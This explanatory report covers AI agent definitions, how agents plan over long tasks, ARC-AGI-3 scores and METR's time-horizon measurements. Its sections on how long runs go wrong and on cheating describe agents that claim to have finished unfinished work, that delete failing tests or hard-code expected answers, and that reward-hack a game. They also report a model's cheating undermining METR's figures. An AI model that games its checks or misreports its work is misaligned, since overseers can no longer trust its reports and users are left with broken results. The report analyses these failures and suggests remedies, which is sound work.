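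The schemes also differ in how much the agent's grade changes overnight. The agent goes up two levels for the user's role, one for autonomy and one for permission, but stays at the same level for control of the program. Its efficacy may fall, because the developer can throw away an isolated copy if something goes wrong. The unattended agent could therefore be safer than the attended one, though someone who knew only its autonomy grade would probably guess the opposite. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this when they say full autonomy is undesirable unless the system is wholly contained, robustly aligned with people's aims and significantly limited in what it can do.

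None of the scales captures recent progress very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already graded 4 for goal complexity in 2025, and the only higher grade requires a system to create its own goals. The agents of 2026 can do much longer and harder tasks but would still get a 4.

For most deployment decisions, the four-part profile with a separate permission grade seems most useful. The user's role helps when designing a product or choosing its settings, but it doesn't show which settings users choose. Control of the program helps when checking how software could fail, but it is a poor basis for a ban because it leaves out approvals and isolation.

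### What a loose definition costs

These schemes have no settled definition of an agent. Bent cites two papers from the same leading AI conference, both with "agent" in their titles. One was about groups of language models that make medical decisions, and the other was about programs that learn hide-and-seek and treasure hunting through reinforcement learning. A test designed for one kind of system would be of little use for the other.

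Bent proposes grading systems that meet minimum requirements for being an agent as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is intermediate in autonomy and coherence, because it cleans unattended and remembers its map, but weakest in learning, because it doesn't get better at cleaning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has no separate grade for learning.

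Companies also define agents differently. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares industry definitions on seven features: autonomy, use of a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy is the only feature that all the definitions require, and companies disagree about what it involves. IBM and OpenAI don't count chatbots as agents, but the consulting firm McKinsey has described them as rudimentary agents.

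Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the problem remained in September 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic still emphasising different properties in their definitions. Bent also wrote the 2025 paper, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the government of Singapore came to a similar view. It wrote in its January 2026 framework for agentic AI that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*).

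A loose definition of agency makes it hard to know which test results are relevant. Lassiter and Bent have started a public compendium that matches existing tests to the five dimensions. One measure in it, the Tool Dexterity Index, adds 1 point each time an agent makes the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 each time it misuses a tool and half a point each time it ignores a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with ten opportunities that chose well six times, misused a tool twice and ignored a better one twice would score (6 − 2 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. The index measures only tool use, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent could remember instructions from the day before.

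CSIS warns that a defence agency buying AI systems might ask for "agentic capabilities" without specifying them. One supplier could then meet the requirement with little more than a chatbot, and another with a system that has more autonomy than the agency realises. CSIS recommends that suppliers state what a system can start by itself and what needs human approval.

Reviewers overseeing a system may not know whether to apply the rules for decision aids or for autonomous machines, and a company can avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful agent an assistant. CSIS adds that even a correctly labelled system can change how an organisation works. For example, a military planning assistant might shorten the debate about a plan and make it unclear whether the staff officers or the system are responsible for the plan's flaws. The brief therefore recommends that reviewers examine the people and procedures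 around a system as well as its technical features.

These problems are plausible, but CSIS doesn't document a failed purchase or a missed risk. Some direct evidence about users comes from a study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, in which people were unsure what agents could do and when to take over from them. Some hesitated to type a request because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. A better definition might not have helped them much, though, since two products that meet it could still behave very differently.

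Some researchers, including Andrew Ng, prefer a broad meaning of "agent" that doesn't exclude new kinds of system. Bent replies that graded dimensions leave room for these if researchers state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. The same approach would work for buyers and regulators, who can specify which actions need approval without using the word "agent".

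## How does an AI agent plan, act and adapt over a long task?

An AI agent working overnight may call its model hundreds of times, but the model doesn't change between calls. How well the agent plans and adapts therefore depends on the growing text record that the harness sends with each call, and on how well the model uses that record.

### From the request to the closing message

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop from one payment company to another without altering any past orders. Besides the request and the list of tools, the record may start with standing instructions and the team's notes on the project. The request leaves out a good deal, such as how to handle refunds or customers who are halfway through a purchase when the change happens. A good agent looks for the answers in the code and, if they aren't there, asks the developer.

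The model then writes a plan to find every file that uses the old company's software, write the replacement, test it, and switch over. The plan is ordinary text that the agent isn't forced to follow, but it stays in the model's input, which makes later steps that fit it more likely. Recent models also write private reasoning before each output, where they can compare options before choosing one.

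The first tool call searches for files that use the old company's software. Suppose the plan assumed there were three such files, but the search finds fourteen, including a script that issues refunds at the end of each month. The model can now add refunds to the plan, whereas a program written in advance would have changed only the three files its author knew about.

After writing the new code, the agent runs the shop's tests. Purchases work but refunds fail, because the new company requires a reference number that the script doesn't send. The agent adds the number and runs the tests again.

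The run ends when the model sends its closing message, unless the harness stops it first at a set limit on steps or spending. In the simplest design, only the model determines whether the work is finished, so the agent can stop too early or keep revising work that was already good enough.

### Remembering what happened

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task soon fills it. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a set of puzzle games that AI agents play without instructions, each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or at least 4,096 characters as text. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. It could therefore hold at most 42 pictures, while a game can produce hundreds.

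That harness also discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of discarding old messages, used compaction, which means summarising the record when it gets too long and continuing from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just overtaken its model on the official test. But it makes sense that these changes would help, and the organisers later found a large gain of the same kind with another OpenAI model.

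Any summary leaves something out. If the payment agent's summary records that the tests passed, but not that the agent skipped the refund tests, the agent may never go back to them. Notes in a file help because the agent can reread the exact words later, even in a new session. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept terse notes while playing ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reproduces this one from a game: "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Notes go out of date, and an agent that trusts an old one can be worse off than an agent with none.

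Another way to save space is to divide the work. A main agent can give a subagent one question, such as which files handle refunds. The subagent reads fifty files in its own context window and returns a paragraph. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness from the company Symbolica AI in which the main agent never interacts with the game directly and only sends out subagents and reads their summaries. The harness solved all three games in an early public preview. But the main agent sees none of the evidence, so it can't easily notice if a subagent overlooks a file.

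Memory is of little use without feedback, and a coding agent gets most of its feedback from tests. Astra created its own feedback in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs as it played. According to ARC Prize, in a maze game with guards it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. When a prediction fails, an agent with such a check knows that its picture of the game is wrong before it makes many more moves based on it.

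### Training on whole tasks

Text from the internet contains plenty of finished programs but probably few complete records of somebody spending six hours on a fault, wrong turns included. Developers supply that experience through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Companies publish few details, but the basic method is simple. The model attempts the same task several times in an isolated copy of the environment, and an automatic check scores each attempt at the end. A common rule for assigning credit is:

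credit for an attempt = its score − the average score of all attempts at that task

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then adjusts the model to make the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. An attempt that met an error, investigated it and went on to succeed gets +0.75, while one that gave up after the same error gets −0.25. Over many thousands of tasks, this favours persistence and recovery from mistakes without anyone writing down how to recover.

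The rule is crude because it gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, including the pointless ones, and a single score may cover hundreds of steps. If all eight attempts fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing, so developers need tasks that it can sometimes complete. Long tasks also take a lot of computing time, since eight attempts at a five-hour task add up to 40 hours.

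All this works best on verifiable tasks, which a program can check quickly. A test suite can score a million attempts at repairing software, but a marketing plan may take months to show results, and nobody can run it eight times in the same market. People or another model can grade such work, but training then favours whatever impresses the grader. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives two conditions for automating a domain with current reasoning models: the underlying model must know enough about the domain, and exact feedback on correctness must be available. "Exact" may be too strong, because a rough grade still carries some information. But the ease of checking code helps explain why agents became good at programming first.

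Training also adapts a model to a particular way of working. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the record, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in conditions they were not trained for.

### How small errors add up

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but never repairs a mistake completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming every step has to succeed and mistakes are independent. If it catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, the rate of unrepaired mistakes falls to 0.1% per step, and it completes the task about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

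| Errors left uncorrected, per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Under these assumptions, cutting uncorrected errors to a tenth lets an agent do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That is why training in error recovery is worth so much. (Whether real agents fail at a constant rate is a question for the measurement of time horizons.)

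The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose a second agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten, but misunderstands the tenth and gets 10% of its steps wrong. Its average error rate is also 1% a step, yet it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% for the first agent. However, errors with a common cause are harder to catch, because an agent that has misread the request will probably misread it again when it checks its work.

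OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts in a test about real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model might have a 91% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. In that case, the most common of five answers would be right about 99% of the time. At the other extreme, it might always get the same 62.5% right and always fail on the rest, so running it again would waste money. The figure alone doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

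This calculation doesn't account for wrong plans. If an agent chooses an unworkable plan for one task in five, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however carefully it carries out the steps. If it completes workable plans 90% of the time, the figure from the table, its overall success rate would be 72%. Some errors also matter more than others, since a clumsy search wastes a few seconds while a deleted database may be lost permanently. The error rate may also change during a task, because a fuller context window can slightly impair performance, as OpenAI notes.

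### A test with no instructions

Most tests of agents begin by stating the task, but in ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to work it out. It sees a grid of coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. It has to find out what these do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. The instructions to the model do include the sentence "Your goal is to win", so the test covers working out what winning involves, which is a narrower skill than deciding what to pursue.

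Scores depend on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The score for each level is the ratio of the human baseline's actions to the agent's, capped at 1.15 and then squared. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 therefore gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those three, it would score 10%. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that the agent won 60% of the games.

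The organisers report that people can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains that a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so the claim doesn't mean that most people can solve each game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

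The official scores come from 55 other games that the organisers keep off the web.

| 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official set-up | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official set-up | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

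The March figure reflects a later revision of the scoring. Under the original rules, the best model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By either figure, the best models went from almost nothing to nearly full marks in about six months. With the Provider Adapter and its maximum reasoning effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid roughly $13 for each human attempt.

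By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not name the harness, though its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. The test no longer distinguishes the leading models from each other, but it still distinguishes them from many others. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of still puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 2.55% and 72.44%. Different harnesses could account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, the scores suggest that a model can be good at solving still puzzles without being good at working out what a puzzle requires.

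It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects a general ability to adapt. Wins in these games are easy to verify, so a company could generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The model stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it, and they aren't evidence about Astra.

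The games are also small. Half of all human attempts lasted under 7.4 minutes, and the rules never change at random. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the open-endedness of the real world and that Astra's result is not proof of artificial general intelligence. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would handle a week of office work.

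### Is the agency in the model or the harness?

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score with the Standard harness. That setting presumably left little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game.

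The headline goes too far, however. The adapter preserves the model's earlier observations and reasoning, but contains no advice on how to play. If someone with severe amnesia used a diary to help solve a puzzle, we would still give them credit for solving it. Memory alone also can't explain the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with similar memory settings, and Astra scored higher on harder games without those settings.

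Some harnesses do supply the strategy. A team at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In the first case, the researchers had done much of the planning. François Chollet, who designed the test, makes a similar distinction, accepting general settings that any customer can use but rejecting harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

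Timaite and Castelle object to treating agency purely as a property of an individual, and these results support them to some extent, because nobody can state Astra's level of agency without naming the harness. But the model works out the rules and forms the plan, while the harness determines how much of that work is still available fifty moves later. This division also shifts over time, because companies tend to build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it.

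A company that assesses an agent's risks by testing the model with a poor harness may badly underestimate what customers will get from it with a better one, and that improvement can arrive without a new model. More machinery does not always help. One winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for open-source agents got its best score with all its extra machinery switched off.

### How long runs go wrong

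An agent can fail to understand its task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes checking where two earlier models went wrong by writing out a correct strategy for each public game, then having coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it. Outside games, there is often no correct strategy to compare with, and three kinds of failure can be hard to spot from the agent's own account.

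In goal drift, the agent gradually starts working towards something other than what the user requested. The payment agent might find that a test fails because of an outdated software library, start upgrading the library, and spend three hours on problems caused by the upgrade. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before. Compaction makes this worse if the summary describes the library problem in detail but shortens the original request to "update payments", dropping the instruction to leave past orders alone. A harness can reduce the risk by putting the user's exact words back into the record after every summary.

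The agent may also report that it has finished when it hasn't. If it changes the code after the tests pass, "all tests pass" may be an honest summary of the record but no longer true. Training can encourage such reports if graders reward confident messages without checking the work. The obvious remedy is for the harness to run the tests itself before it accepts the agent's final message.

That remedy works only if passing the tests means the work is good. An agent whose goal is to make the tests pass can delete the failing one, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. If one of the two successful attempts in the earlier example repaired the program and the other deleted the test, the credit rule gives both +0.75, and the model becomes more likely to do either.

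This problem is older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race. The ARC-AGI-3 team demonstrated the weakness of its own public games by releasing a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every game.

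Developers can make the tests read-only and keep a second set that the agent never sees. Hidden tests catch code that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests, but not mistakes that nobody thought to test for. If no test compares the shop's past orders before and after the change, the payment agent can corrupt them and still pass every test.

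## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured, and how fast is it growing?

The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. By November 2026, the best models had reached about a working week, according to press accounts of METR's latest results.

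*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, points out that the horizon is different from the time an agent can work unattended, though people often take a week-long horizon to mean that the AI can work alone for a week. An agent might take one hour or two days to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours, and METR's calculation ignores the difference. A harness could also keep a weak model running for a month, even if the model's horizon was only a few minutes.

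### Timing people and testing models

In a blog post, METR (2025) explains why it measured tasks by how long they take people. AI agents seemed to have most of the skills and knowledge needed for single steps, but to struggle to string many steps together. The time people needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts very different tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The shortest are single steps in a software developer's work, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST covers longer software tasks, and RE-Bench contains research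 problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

One of the longest tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies while avoiding duplicates. The instructions are 3,000 words long. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* cites METR data showing that human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method as of early 2026, when it had 228 tasks. People and AIs received the same instructions, and the same program scored their work. Typically about four software engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours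 20 minutes, because the slowest person has more influence on it. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid timings, for instance because too few people succeeded.

METR then ran each AI on the tasks several times without help and recorded which runs succeeded.

### From successes to a horizon

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t. METR uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

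ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is 50% and about 1.386 when p is 80%. The computer chooses α and β for each AI so that the curve fits its successes and failures as closely as possible. α sets how capable the AI is overall, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Setting the left side to zero gives:

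50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task in a large family less weight. A family of nine tasks counts about as much as three unrelated tasks.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is enough to reconstruct its curve. The log odds of success fall from 1.386 to 0 over the 3.42 doublings from 27 to 289 minutes, so β is 1.386 / 3.42, or 0.405. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, 0.73 doublings beyond 289. Its log odds are therefore −0.405 × 0.73, or about −0.30, which is a 43% chance of success.

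The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes again measured in human time. This is the earlier calculation about uncorrected errors, with minutes instead of steps. The agent's chance of success then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t / 50% horizon)

The two models agree at 289 minutes, by construction, and nowhere else.

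| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

If the failure rate is constant, an AI's 80% horizon is about 32% of its 50% horizon, which would be 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. Its fitted 80% horizon was 27 minutes, or 9% of its 50% horizon. Two OpenAI models came closer to Ord's prediction without matching it. In figures that the LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 18%. The same horizons for o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 22%.

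Real agents thus seem to fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, probably because tasks of the same length require different skills. An agent that is bad at reading diagrams will fail a ten-minute task that depends on one, but it may complete a five-hour task made of steps it knows well. Such failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

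Nguyen and Fithian's results support one feature of Ord's model, which is that every AI's curve has the same shape, although the particular shape Ord's model uses looks too steep. They found that a version of METR's formula with the same β for every AI was better at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to on 11 of 12 measures. Both figures in the bottom row of the table are unreliable, because the original suite had very few tasks anywhere near that long.

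### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last two rows below come from later results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
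| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a newer suite |

The doubling time between two models is:

doubling time = time elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. METR fits a line through many models instead of comparing pairs, but it also found faster recent growth. When it introduced a new suite in January, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

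METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same report found that the models still fell short of people on work that depends on judgment.

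A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The press figures are plausible, since a rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would mean the horizon doubled every four months. But they are second-hand and lack uncertainty intervals, and the November task suite contains longer tasks than the one METR used for Claude Opus 4.6.

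### The same models on different tasks

Measured time horizons can change considerably when the task suite changes. METR, which posts new results on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls the original version Time Horizon 1.0 and the January 2026 version Time Horizon 1.1. For 1.1, METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

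GPT-5's measured task length rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite to 3 hours 34 minutes on the second, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about nine minutes to about four. The models were released 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time between them is 5.3 months on the first suite and 3.7 months on the second. Some of the faster growth that METR reported in January therefore came from changing the tasks rather than from newer models.

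The faster figure may still be right. The second suite has more long tasks, so it should measure recent models better. But comparing doubling times from different suites can't show that progress has sped up.

The agreement between the suites on the long-run trend is also weaker evidence than it seems. METR found a doubling time of 196 days whether it used the old estimates alone or combined them with the new ones. But it had not re-estimated GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both trend lines start from the same three points, and points at the end of a line strongly influence its slope. METR says it can't directly compare the two suites' growth rates over the whole period.

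### Too few long tasks

To measure an AI's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few difficult tasks to establish an upper limit. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it didn't think the upper figure reflected the model's actual abilities, but it had too few long tasks to rule that figure out. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval was 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

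An interval this wide makes short-term trends almost meaningless. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from 3 to 12 hours in six months, doubling every three months. But the doubling time would be about eight months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours and about six weeks if it was 66 hours, and GPT-5's figure is uncertain too. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. The longer trend is much more reliable, because even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 75 times GPT-4's horizon.

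METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to technical choices in the analysis as models completed more of the suite, which leaves few failures to analyze. In March, it explained that it had made a mistake with regularization, which stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

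METR responded by treating estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with such estimates when fitting a trend. The longer tasks in the November suite are the obvious remedy, but they depend on good estimates of how long people would take to complete them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the problem is partly METR's choice of a 50% success rate. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only by this low standard, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He has a point. The same model's 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and a company could not rely on an agent that corrupts its accounts half the time, however long the tasks it can complete.

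But 50% has a statistical advantage, because that is where the data give the most information about an AI's position on the curve. At very high success rates, the estimated horizon depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. Extending METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's model gives about four minutes. To tell which is closer, METR would need many short tasks without faults, because even one broken task in a hundred could keep an AI from reaching 99%. People did not always succeed at METR's tasks either, so an AI's 50% success rate shouldn't be compared with a perfect human record.

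### How long would a person take?

Nathan Witkin is more critical in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample, drawn largely from its researchers' own peers. If those people were unusually slow, every measured horizon is too long. He also thinks the tasks are unrealistic, which would limit how far the results apply to ordinary jobs.

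METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, although that figure may come from two or three successful attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for the time horizons 14% wider. It also found that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

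The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version because it depends on the ratio between models' horizons. If METR's engineers took 2.3 times as long as they should have on every task, then the horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are both 2.3 times too long, and the ratio between them stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

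Some errors understate what AI can do. METR estimates how long a task takes from successful human attempts only. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, three hours is too low an estimate. Accounting for failed attempts raised the AIs' time horizons by 28–47%.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the estimated growth rate. Suppose one model has a horizon of 1 hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of 8 hours. The horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. But if the engineers who did METR's long tasks work twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the second model's horizon would be 16 hours at the slower engineers' pace, and the doubling time would be three months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias because METR has not published the necessary data, and asked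 METR to provide it.

The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster, which would cut a working week to half a day. He says METR knew about this gap. Whether it is a flaw depends on how the figure is used. A company that would otherwise hire a competent newcomer to the project should use METR's figure, while one that already employs a specialist should use something closer to Naam's.

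These corrections matter a lot to anyone who needs to know whether an agent can handle a particular six-hour job, but they are small compared with the 180-fold increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours. Witkin's criticism is therefore good evidence against trusting a single horizon to within a factor of two, but it doesn't account for the growth. ErnestScribbler's result tests only the human times, and a different choice of tasks can change the doubling time by far more than 10%, as the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results show.

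### When the agent cheats

An agent can get past the automatic scorer by cheating, for instance by deleting a failing test. METR then has to decide whether to count the run as a success because the scorer accepted it, count it as a failure because the agent didn't do the task, or leave it out.

Suppose an AI attempts a set of tasks ten times. It succeeds without cheating four times, passes by cheating three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 57% if the cheating runs are dropped. Going from 40% to 70% raises the log odds by 1.25. On a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, with β at 0.405, a change of that size across the whole suite would double the horizon 3.1 times, making it more than eight times as long.

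None of the three rules for scoring runs in which an agent cheats is clearly right. The agent might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting the run as a failure underestimates its ability. Dropping the run assumes that the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do, which is unlikely if it cheats when it gets stuck. METR had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and did not consider its figures for that model robust. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule for someone who wants to use the agent, because the work still hasn't been done.

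### Is each doubling the same size?

Even if METR had thousands of long tasks, perfect human times and no cheating, it would still be unclear what a doubling of the horizon means. To claim that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, one needs a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in capability, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no such scale exists, because every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical with it, and may exaggerate or understate the real differences.

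Nguyen and Fithian found a stretch of this kind in METR's own data. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They dropped that assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. METR's assumption was close to correct except between 2 and 30 minutes, where a typical 30-minute task was only slightly harder for an AI than a typical 2-minute one.

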